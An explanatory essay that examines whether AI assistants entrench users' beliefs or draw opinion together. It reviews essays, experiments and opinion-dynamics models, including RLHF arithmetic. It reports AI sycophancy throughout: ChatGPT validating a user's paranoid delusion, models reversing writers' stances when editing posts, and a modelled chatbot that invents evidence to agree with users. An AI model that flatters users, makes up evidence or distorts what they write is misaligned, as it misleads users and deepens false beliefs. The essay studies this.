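# Do AI Assistants Entrench Each User's Beliefs or Pull Everyone Toward the Same Views?

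## How AI assistants could push opinions apart or together

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). People often ask these programs what is true, how a country should be run or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. The answers could change how opinion is distributed across a society, but researchers and commentators disagree about whether they would push opinions apart or together.

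An assistant's answer depends on its training, its instructions and the information it has about the user. Assistants are built on large language models, which gain their knowledge and habits of expression by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Preference training then adjusts the model to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. The score often comes from a reward model, which predicts those ratings. The company or developer running the assistant places instructions called a system prompt before each conversation. OpenAI reportedly used one to tell GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe", according to an essay on Writing Partners. The assistant also uses the words of the user's question and may use personalization (memory, a profile, past conversations or settings). Some users also choose a persona, which is a character, tone or viewpoint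 for the assistant to adopt.

An assistant's default is the answer it gives when the user has changed no settings and revealed nothing about themselves. The training text and, in most cases, the system prompt are the same for all users of a product, so both favour a common default. Information about the user pushes answers apart, because it differs from person to person. Preference training could have either effect. Everyone gets the same trained model, but if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will agree with each user, whatever their view.

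An assistant can agree with its users in two ways. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or merits warrant. Mirroring means giving users different answers to match the views each has stated or seems to hold. An assistant that calls every business plan brilliant is sycophantic but isn't mirroring, because it tells everyone the same thing. One that recommends different parties to a socialist and a conservative who each ask how to vote is mirroring, though it may have good reason to.

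### The case for convergence

In a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", the philosopher Dan Williams argued that assistants will draw people together. He wrote that social media moved influence away from experts and gatekeepers and toward the beliefs and speaking styles of the general public, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces the word "technocratising" to Williams's essay.

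Part of the reasoning is that people often feel talked down to when an expert corrects them, and so hold their views more firmly. An assistant can address a person's particular doubts at any length and deliver expert opinion "without such status threats", in the words of Williams, quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. The journalist Eric Levitz, who brought the argument to a wider audience in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), adds that these conversations are generally private, so a user can concede a point without losing face. Both writers also expect companies that sell expert-level answers to want them to be accurate.

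Williams built on Dylan Matthews's earlier piece *Pro-social media*, which sorts communication technologies into "converging" and "diverging" ones. A converging technology exposes people to more similar perspectives and builds a shared picture of reality. Matthews's main example is American network television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. NBC, ABC and CBS supplied nearly all of it, and in the mid-1960s about 90 percent of the television sets in use at the dinner hour showed one of their newscasts. With so few competitors, none gained much by standing out, and all three relied on official sources. Politically slanted cable channels later split this audience, as Levitz recounts, and social media split it much further by giving each user a separate feed.

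Matthews likens assistants to television because, until a user supplies context, they "behave basically the same way for everyone", and Matthews suspects most people supply very little. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reaches a similar view by looking at how assistants are made: a handful of companies hire from the same small pool of researchers, train on overlapping text that heavily overrepresents newspapers and academic publishers, and teach their models to stay near mainstream expert opinion. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested widely used chatbots and reported that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions.

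None of the proponents thinks convergence is entirely good. Television's consensus was narrow, and Matthews recalls that CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Hvylya quotes Williams as conceding that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society". If everyone consults nearly the same adviser, an error in the advice reaches everyone, and fewer people hold the dissenting view that might expose it. Hvylya also reports that Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on personal experience of using the models. The expected effect is also modest. Williams thinks a change in immigration policy would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

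The historical comparison is weaker than it first looks. Matthews treats the printing press as the classic diverging technology, because it spread Protestant ideas and let readers compare contradictory texts. The Argument points out that the press also allowed tighter central surveillance of written work and helped London's English displace other varieties. An essay in Public Seminar (2025) groups the press with radio and television as inventions that enlarged the audience but left production mostly with wealthy elites. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) objects that the state and capital tend to absorb each new medium, which would make ownership at least as important as the technology. The harm that assistants are supposed to undo is also uncertain. Studies link social media use to polarization, but *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024)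 cautions that changing people's feeds would not necessarily reduce it.

The Argument also responds to the objection that a few assistants can still give billions of people whatever case they ask for. It replies that production is still centralized even if the output varies. That is true, but users form their opinions from the output. Three companies could in principle serve a billion different answers, so the small number of producers is only weak evidence that opinions will converge. Much depends on how far the answers people actually get differ from the default ones. Matthews acknowledges this and names sycophancy as the greatest reason for doubt.

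### The case for fragmentation

The opposing worry is that an assistant that flatters its user could push that user further toward the views they already hold, as like-minded friends do to one another. Social scientists have studied such groups of friends for decades. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, found that people who discuss an issue with like-minded others tend to end up further in the direction they already favoured. Opponents of a minimum wage, for example, tend to become more opposed after talking to one another.

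In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The division between the cities grew, while the members of each group came to agree more closely with one another.

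A much more recent experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), found that talking politics made people more extreme when everyone in the group was on the same side, but had little or no effect in mixed groups. The researchers measured how far each person's view lay from the midpoint of the scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (as extreme as possible). In one-sided groups, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during discussion. In mixed groups, it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be chance.

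The management scholar William Brady and the psychologist Eli Finkel, both at Northwestern University, argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026) that sycophancy combined with advertising revenue will produce assistants that validate what users already believe and leave them more convinced of "the idiocy and turpitude" of the other side. They accept that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but reply that those chatbots were instructed to challenge users with evidence, which is the opposite of what a company would build to hold attention.

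Personalization is a second reason to worry that assistants entrench beliefs. Long-term conversation history can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026). In an extreme case described by Levitz, ChatGPT eventually agreed with a man that his mother was poisoning him through the car vents, after he had pressed his paranoid beliefs on it for months. It would generally not say yes to a first-time user who asked the same question. Such cases are rare, but they matter because Matthews's claim about uniform behaviour holds only until the model has context about the user, and memory features supply that context without the user having to type it.

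Fragmentation is also what most specialists expect. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, from economics to computer science, to predict what an assistant would do to people's choices in their experiment, and 82.3 percent predicted that it would push opposed people further apart. (On average it did the reverse.)

The analogy with a circle of friends is imperfect, however. A slanted social media feed seems to show users that their friends, or people who share their social identity, support a position. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* observes that a conversation with a chatbot carries no such information. An assistant can still supply the arguments an ally would. But it has also learned from text written by the other side, so even a reply that supports the user's view may include some of that side's arguments.

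### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Polarization" has so many meanings that Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, listed nine and said that the list was incomplete. For assistants, four outcomes need separate measurement:

- the gap between camps, meaning the distance between the average positions of people who began on opposite sides
- the spread of views within each camp
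- the position of the average across the whole population
- hostility between camps

Here polarization means that the gap between camps widens, and depolarization means that it narrows. Homogenization means that views or expression become less varied across a population, including when views within a camp become more alike. Hostility between camps is called affective polarization.

An example with six people on a scale from 0 to 10 shows that the first three need not go together. Three people start in a low camp, at 1, 4 and 4, and three in a high camp, at 6, 6 and 9.

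| What happens | Low camp | High camp | Gap between camp averages | Range within each camp | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Each person moves one point outward | 0, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Each camp gathers around one position | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 3, 4.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 5.5, 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
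| Everyone moves one point up | 2, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

When each camp gathers around one position, the gap between the camps grows from 4 to 6 and disagreement within them disappears, so polarization and homogenization happen together. An assistant could produce this result if it recognized each user's side and gave everyone on that side the same strong argument. The two people at 4 would harden, and the one at 1 would soften a little. The Colorado groups moved in much the same way without any AI.

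An assistant that confirmed each person's existing views could push the camps apart without making the members of each camp more alike. In the table, moving everyone one point outward yields the same gap of 6 but preserves the differences within each camp. Comparing such an assistant to a like-minded circle blurs this distinction, because a circle also makes its members more alike.

Different measures can even give opposite results for the same change in opinions. Bramson and colleagues define "spread" as the distance between the two most extreme people, and one measure of what they call "dispersion" as the average distance from the mean. When the camps gather at 2 and 8, spread falls from 8 to 6, but the average distance from the mean rises from 2 to 3. Researchers also need to know who belongs to which camp. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) shows that opinions in a whole population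 can form a single hump even when two groups within it differ, and the division appears only when each group is plotted separately.

The table leaves out hostility because it can't be determined from people's positions on an issue. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) computes it separately, as people's average warmth toward their own group minus their average warmth toward the other. If everyone rates their own group 8 out of 10 and the other group 3, the difference is 5, whether the groups are one point apart on the issue or six.

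Some of the dispute between the two hypotheses disappears when we consider each outcome separately. Williams's central claim is that average opinion should shift toward expert opinion, and the caveat about lost diversity concerns the variety of opinions. Brady and Finkel worry about contempt and the gap between people's views. All of them could be right about these different outcomes. They disagree directly about the gap, which Matthews expects to narrow and Brady and Finkel expect to widen.

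### Beliefs, moral judgements and wording

An assistant can also bring people closer together on the facts of an event without bringing them closer on whether it was right. In Matthews's main example, a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in assistant, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Others asked whether the agent had been justified in using lethal force. The first is a question of fact, which video can help to settle. The second also depends on how much danger a person must face before killing is permissible. Grok answered no to both, and Matthews found that rival models gave similar replies. But a reader could accept the first answer and still think the shooting was justified.

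An assistant can make people's writing more alike without making their opinions more alike. Two people who use the same assistant to write opposing letters to a newspaper may produce the same style of paragraph and the same phrases. Uniform prose is therefore evidence that people express themselves in similar ways, but little evidence of what they think. An assistant can also adapt its tone to each user while giving them all the same conclusion. In that case, a test that scores tone will find mirroring, and a test that scores conclusions will find none.

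### Assistants compared with what?

To find out whether assistants push people apart, researchers have to compare people who use one with similar people who do not. Many experiments instead compare two assistants, usually a flattering one and a neutral or critical one, which doesn't show whether either pushes people apart. Suppose the gap among the six people stays at 4 without an assistant, falls to 3 after a conversation with an ordinary assistant, and falls to 3.5 after one with a flattering assistant. Researchers who compare only the two assistants will correctly report that flattery leaves the gap half a point wider. Both assistants brought the camps closer together, but readers may well conclude from that report that flattering assistants polarize.

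Conlon and Schwardmann designed their experiment around this problem. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to decide without any chat (the no-AI control), after talking with an ordinary assistant, or after talking with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Polarization is the difference between the average choices of those who leaned one way and those who leaned the other, and the control shows how large that difference would have been without AI. Comparing the two assistants also isolates the effect of the extra sycophancy.

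A no-AI control also has a limit, because it represents a person who thinks the matter over alone. Outside the laboratory, that person might have searched the web, watched the news or asked a friend. Assistants already displace some of this. The Argument cites a March 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results were half as likely to click on a link. The effect on a society depends partly on what the assistant replaces. An assistant that widens the gap between people's views slightly compared with solitary thought could still narrow it compared with an hour on a partisan feed. The same assistant could widen the gap a good deal if it replaces an argument with a colleague who votes the other way.

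## Mathematical models of a population that consults assistants

An assistant's effect on a society depends partly on what its users tell each other. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole society for years, so researchers have written equations and simulations of populations in which people hear from both an AI and one another. Researchers use these models to work out what would follow from a set of assumptions, which helps them identify which facts about assistants and their users matter most. The models can't establish how real people or assistants behave.

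### How a network magnifies a small bias

Many of these models descend from one that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. If influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, everybody eventually agrees, which is plainly not what happens in real societies. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen allowed for lasting disagreement by giving each person an innate opinion that they never fully abandon. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), a person's next opinion is

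λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions

Neighbours are the people whose opinions this person hears, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness. (The review *Opinion dynamics* uses the same letter for the opposite quantity, susceptibility to others.)

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, placed an AI between the neighbours. It might polish a post before the writer publishes it, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years, or explain the post to readers. Either way, a neighbour's opinion x reaches other people as f(x). In the simplest version,

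f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where m is the slope and ν is the neutral point. An opinion at the neutral point passes through unchanged, and any other opinion moves toward it. With a slope of 0.8, each opinion moves a fifth of the way, and the difference between any two opinions shrinks to 0.8 of its former size. The effect is the same as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν.

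Tsirtsis and colleagues based the model on editing experiments. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, starting from texts that people had written, and told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text's stance from 0 to 1 before and after editing. On most topics the edits leaned in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Some edits reversed the writer's position. Google's gemma-3-12b-it turned 61 percent of the anti-feminist posts into posts that the classifiers scored as favourable to feminism, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna did so with 19 percent. Some reversals may be scoring errors, since the classifiers were right about only 82 percent of human-written posts on feminism. Others are real. In at least one, a model apparently missed the sarcasm in a post that mocked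 alarm about melting ice and included the hashtag "climatechangehoax", and rewrote it as a sincere warning about the Arctic. The main analysis leaves reversals out because few users would publish them, but including them gave similar results.

The company running an assistant can change the direction of such a bias. Adding "You support conservative views" to the system prompt weakened or reversed the lean toward liberal positions on some topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature of X that uses Grok, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the writer's position more often on pro-life posts than on pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to one line of published instructions in which X asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary".

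A bias that is small in any single post can add up. Call the AI's one-off bias B: the average change it would make if it edited everyone's innate opinion once. People give their neighbours a weight of 1 − λ, so the first round of edited posts moves average opinion by (1 − λ)B. In the next round people write from these shifted opinions, and the AI edits them again. A fraction m(1 − λ) of the earlier shift survives, on top of a new push of (1 − λ)B. Adding up all the rounds gives a total shift of

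B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The network magnifies the bias whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which requires people to be fairly easy to influence. In a stubborn population, it reduces the bias instead. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Under this formula, the average never moves past the neutral point, however easily people are influenced.

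Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users without the simplifying assumptions. They estimated f from gemma's edits instead of assuming a straight line, and let only some users adopt the AI. When 60 percent did, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were easily influenced, the two sides were nearly equal in number, and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side. Because 8.9 is a ratio, the shift itself can be small if the original bias was tiny. With λ at 0.3 and any slope below 1, the straight-line formula can't give a ratio above 2.33.

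### Two camps and one assistant

These results concern the population's average opinion. To see what happens to the gap between camps, suppose half the population starts at 0.25 and the other half at 0.75, and the AI has a slope of 0.8 and a neutral point of 0.6. One pass through the AI turns 0.25 into 0.32 and 0.75 into 0.72. The gap falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the average rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If λ is 0.3, the network multiplies that rise by 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, and the average settles about 0.032 above where it began.

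In this example, the slope alone determines how the gap between the two camps changes. The neutral point affects only where the camps end up. A slope below 1 shrinks the difference between any two opinions, so it narrows the gap and also brings the members of each camp closer together. Depolarization and homogenization therefore always happen together in this model.

The same formula can describe an assistant that people consult directly, if f(x) is the position its answer supports when the user's own view is x. The slope then measures how much the assistant mirrors its users. An assistant with a slope of 0 gives everyone the same answer, and one with a slope of 1 gives each user their own opinion back. At a slope of 0.8, the assistant mirrors a great deal, giving one camp an answer at 0.32 and the other an answer at 0.72. Yet each answer is closer to the middle than the camp's own view,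 so people who move toward the answer they get will move toward each other. Detecting mirroring is therefore not enough to show that an assistant polarizes. This would fit the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which an ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between people's choices despite being measurably sycophantic.

### An assistant that exaggerates

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume a slope below 1, so in their straight-line model an AI can only bring opinions closer together. The calculations from here to the end of the next subsection go beyond their paper by applying the formula to assistants that exaggerate users' beliefs.

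With a slope of 1.2 and a neutral point of 0.5, the AI pushes opinions away from the neutral point. An opinion of 0.25 becomes 0.20 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.80, so the gap between them grows from 0.50 to 0.60.

The long-run result depends heavily on whom people listen to. If each camp listens only to itself, the gap settles at λ / (1 − m(1 − λ)) times its original size. If instead people give a quarter of their attention to the other camp, the term m(1 − λ) is halved, because what they hear from the other side partly cancels what they hear from their own. With λ at 0.3, the gaps are:

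| Slope | After one pass | Long run, each camp listens only to itself | Long run, a quarter of attention goes to the other camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 1 (no AI) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The figure of 0.94 is slightly too high, because the straight line eventually produces opinions above 1 and below 0. Capping opinions at 0 and 1 reduces the gap to 0.85. Either way, an exaggeration that is modest in one exchange nearly doubles the gap between closed camps.

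In the last column, contact with the other side affects the gap between the camps far more than the assistant does. Even with the exaggerating assistant, the camps end up much closer than they began. A researcher who compared only the gap before and after would wrongly conclude that this assistant reduced polarization, because without it the gap would have fallen slightly further, to 0.23.

Some language models seem to exaggerate opinions. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how opinions changed when language models playing simulated people expressed them in words. GPT models stretched opinions outward on both sides, much like a slope above 1. Llama models shifted all opinions downward, and Claude exaggerated mainly on the negative side. When the simulated people were not anchored to their initial views, uneven distortions built up until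 the whole group agreed confidently on a wrong answer. Anchored groups stayed close to where they would have been without the distortion. But the models were playing simulated people, which is a different task from answering a real user.

The editing experiments leave the slope uncertain. One edit moved a mildly feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97, and another moved a mildly religious post from 0.23 to 0.06 on the atheism scale. Both posts became more extreme, but each also moved in the direction the models favoured on that topic. Evidence of a slope above 1 would require the same model to move posts on opposite sides of a single topic further apart.

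### More than one assistant

People use different assistants, and some may narrow the gap while others widen it. Suppose that a share p of each camp uses an assistant with a slope of m2, which is above 1, and the rest use one with a slope of m1, which is below 1. After one pass, the gap between the camps' averages is its original size multiplied by

(1 − p)m1 + p × m2

The gap stays the same when this equals 1. Solving for p gives the break-even share:

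p = (1 − m1) / (m2 − m1)

With slopes of 0.8 and 1.2, the break-even share is one half. If the exaggerating assistant has a slope of 1.6, the share falls to a quarter. If the ordinary assistant barely narrows the gap, with a slope of 0.95, and the exaggerating one has a slope of 1.2, the share is a fifth. A product with a minority of the market could therefore determine whether the gap widens or narrows overall.

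This formula covers a single pass. Over repeated passes, the break-even share can fall because exaggeration compounds. If each assistant's users hear only from members of their own camp who use the same assistant, the break-even share for slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 drops from 50 percent to about 27 percent, or 31 percent if opinions are capped at the ends of the scale.

The formula also assumes that both camps divide between the assistants in the same proportions. If people choose assistants by political side, two assistants that each have a slope below 1 can still drive the camps apart. Suppose both have a slope of 0.8, but the low camp's assistant has a neutral point of 0.2 and the high camp's has one of 0.9. The low camp moves from 0.25 to 0.24 and the high camp from 0.75 to 0.78, so the gap grows from 0.50 to 0.54. This happens even though neither assistant exaggerates or flatters anyone,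 and each would narrow the gap if everybody used it. With equal slopes below 1, the gap grows whenever the neutral points are further apart than the camps.

### An oracle that averages everyone's opinion

The neutral point has been fixed so far, but an AI that learns from what people write will change as they do. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) simulates 500 people and an "oracle" whose opinion is always the average of theirs. Under a rule called bounded confidence, each person averages only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. Without an oracle, if that distance is small, the population stays in separate clusters because people in each cluster ignore the others.

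When everyone gave the oracle some weight, even just 1 percent, all 500 people converged on one opinion. At that weight, each round moves every cluster 1 percent of the way toward the same point, so the distance between two clusters halves about every 69 rounds. Once they come within range of each other, they merge. When people heeded the oracle only if its opinion was close to theirs, separate clusters usually survived, because the people furthest from the average, whom the oracle would have moved the most, ignored it.

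Rodrigo's convergence result depends on nobody having an innate opinion to return to. We can put the two camps from the earlier example into this model, keeping λ at 0.3 and letting each camp listen only to itself and the oracle. An oracle with a weight of 1 percent then reduces the gap only from 0.50 to 0.49, however long we wait. Even at 32 percent, the highest weight that Rodrigo tried, a gap of 0.29 remains. Anchoring to innate opinions therefore determines whether a weak but universal influence eventually erases disagreement or hardly affects it.

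People can also agree on something false, so Rodrigo gave the question a true answer, 0.8, and let some people have direct evidence of it. If everyone had this evidence, everyone eventually reached the truth, but the oracle could slow them down by first gathering them around the current average. If only a few had it, the oracle could help. Without an oracle, informed people who strongly trusted their evidence moved toward the truth so fast that others stopped taking their opinions into account. The oracle kept the population together, and if people gave it enough weight, an informed 5 percent could bring everyone else toward the truth. Rodrigo expected an oracle that learned only from the informed people to do better, but this made little difference to how close the population came to the truth.

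Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied accuracy more thoroughly. In their model, each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of information, and the best possible conclusion is the average of all these pieces. People then learn from one another and from an AI that keeps retraining on what the population believes. Nobody is anchored in this model either, so everyone always ends up agreeing. The model therefore can't be used to test whether AI polarizes people, only to measure how far their shared belief ends up from the best possible conclusion.

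Suppose a society has a majority group and a minority group, and people listen mostly to their own group. The majority's information then counts for too much even without AI. An AI that retrains quickly absorbs this imbalance, feeds it back to everyone, and retrains on the result. The related "lock-in hypothesis" is that such loops can entrench a population's existing beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in strongly segregated societies, if retraining is too fast, essentially no way of weighting the two groups in the training data improves accuracy across the whole range of conditions they consider, whereas some weightings do if retraining is slow enough.

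Giving the minority more weight improves accuracy when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also reduces accuracy when they hardly mix. Giving the majority too much weight is always harmful. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, for instance, any AI that gives the majority more than 80 percent of the training weight leaves society less accurate than it would be with no AI.

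In this model, specialized AIs improve accuracy on every topic, compared with having no AI, if each one learns about a topic only from the community with first-hand knowledge of it. Replacing them with a single global AI reduces accuracy on at least one topic. This result depends on each community relying most on the AI that specializes in what that community knows. A partisan assistant that learns only from its own side would not necessarily meet that condition.

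### When agreement counts as evidence

In all the averaging models, an answer that matches a user's opinion has no effect, so someone at 0.75 who hears 0.75 stays at 0.75. Many people who worry about sycophancy instead expect agreement to make the user more certain. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this possibility in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

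The simulated user tries to decide whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe," is true. The user starts out 50 percent confident in the claim and is an ideal Bayesian, who revises their confidence exactly as probability theory requires given what they think they know. In each round, the user voices an opinion, picking a side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user voiced, and makes something up if necessary.

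The user believes the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies the odds of one side by 1.5. A lead of twelve reports for one side is enough to make the user 99 percent confident in it. If the user happens to voice the false side first, a sycophantic reply makes that side look more likely, so the user is more likely to voice it again and receive more support. Another user can start in the same state, voice the true side first, and become certain of the truth. The population splits even though nobody held an opinion at the start and the chatbot has no position of its own.

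Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one, so made-up evidence doesn't fully explain the effect.

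Two remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still misled some users by choosing which truths to mention. Users were misled much less often when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was. These users were most vulnerable to moderate sycophancy, because they soon recognized and discounted a chatbot that nearly always agreed with them. Selective truth misled them more than invented evidence did, probably because it is harder to detect.

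The model shows that sycophancy can split a population of rational people, but it lacks a realistic control without AI. A user without the chatbot would have no newspapers, friends or other sources, and so would stay at 50 percent. The users also treat 100 replies from one program as 100 separate pieces of evidence. People who tire of hearing the same point would change their beliefs less.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also models the influence of other people. In its network, a person's belief changes through a tendency to drift toward one of two stable states (one accurate and one delusional), pressure to conform to neighbours, and chance. People started out almost undecided, yet the network as a whole stayed in the delusional state. Conformity kept people together in the error that sycophancy had encouraged, so they shared a false belief instead of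 splitting into two camps.

The network escaped the delusional state when a small number of its best-connected members, whom Ghosh and colleagues call teachers, ignored social pressure and moved steadily toward the truth. With a fixed budget, a few highly connected teachers who learned quickly brought the network out sooner than a larger number who learned slowly, provided that the teachers started out sufficiently mistaken. The model assumes that a stable delusional state exists, however, and includes sycophancy only through that assumption. It can therefore show how a population might leave such a state, but it is not evidence that ordinary assistants create one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. This adjustment makes spirals faster.

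### Simulated group discussions

Equation-based models represent an assistant's answer as a number. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) instead used actual text, with language models playing both the assistant and the people. It simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, including one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Each simulated user rated a statement on a five-point scale, exchanged views with other users and sometimes an assistant, and then rated it again, for seven rounds. The assistant had instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral. It had either no information about the user, the user's previous answer, or a profile with details such as religion.

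Grisold and Schneider compared each group's average rating with that of groups that had no assistant. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information about the user changed the average by 0.07 points, and a disagreeing one changed it by 0.12. Giving the disagreeing assistant a profile of the user increased the change to 0.21. A profile also strengthened the effect of an agreeing assistant by a smaller amount, and made no significant difference to a neutral one. Giving the assistant the user's previous answer had much less effect, perhaps because a profile provides more material for tailoring an argument to the person.

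A neutral assistant had a larger effect in groups of similar people (0.12 points) than in mixed groups (0.07 points). Grisold and Schneider suggest that it pulled one-sided groups back toward the middle, which is plausible, but their measure records only the size of the opinion change, not the direction. The measure also can't be negative, so random differences between simulations push it above zero even if the assistant has no effect. More basically, a language model playing a religious voter may respond to a tailored argument as its training text suggests such a voter would, while real voters may respond differently.

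### What researchers would need to measure

The models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions, and most of those assumptions are measurable.

The slope and neutral point are the easiest to estimate. A researcher could ask an assistant the same question on behalf of users who hold a range of views, score the position each answer supports, and plot the scores against the users' views. The line through the plotted points gives the slope, and the neutral point is where an answer matches the user's own view. Both could vary with the topic, the assistant and how much the assistant knows about the user. The average bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues report for each topic can't replace this measurement, because it combines the slope with the neutral point.

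Measuring how answers affect people is harder. Researchers would need to find out how far people move toward an answer and how much of the change remains weeks later, since anchored people drift back. They would also need to find out how people respond when an answer simply agrees with them. If people stay where they were, the averaging models are a reasonable guide, and only an assistant that exaggerates users' views widens the gap between them. If people become more certain or more extreme than similar people who consulted no assistant, even an assistant with a slope of 1 or slightly less could polarize its users.

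The long-run gap also depends on whether the two camps choose different assistants and how much they still hear from each other. When they hear very little, small errors in the slope become serious. For closed camps with λ at 0.3, raising the slope from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the gap only from 0.34 to 0.41, but raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the gap from 0.65 to at least 0.85.

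## What training on user approval teaches a model

An assistant's slope is the difference between the answers two users get, divided by the difference between the users' own views. It depends partly on preference training. The same training method can lower the slope to 0, so that everyone gets the majority's answer, or raise it above 1, so that each side gets a more extreme version of its own view. The result depends largely on whether the model can tell which side a user is on.

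### One formula, two outcomes

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, called its reward, that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the difference in reward between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41.

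The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer with a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The smaller β is, the more a difference in reward matters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1.

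The effect can be strong. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B, the model starts out giving each answer half the time, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds in favor of A are 1.5 to 1. Dividing the reward by 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98 percent of the time and B only about 2 percent. Slocum and colleagues calculate that with an 80/20 split, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

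Now suppose the same raters belong to two camps, with 62.5 percent in one and 37.5 percent in the other, and members of each camp prefer their own answer 90 percent of the time. The overall split is still 60/40, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. But if prompts reveal which camp the user belongs to, the reward model can learn a separate reward for each. Within a camp the odds are 9 to 1, and raising them to the tenth power gives about 3.5 billion to 1, so the model gives each camp its own answer practically every time.

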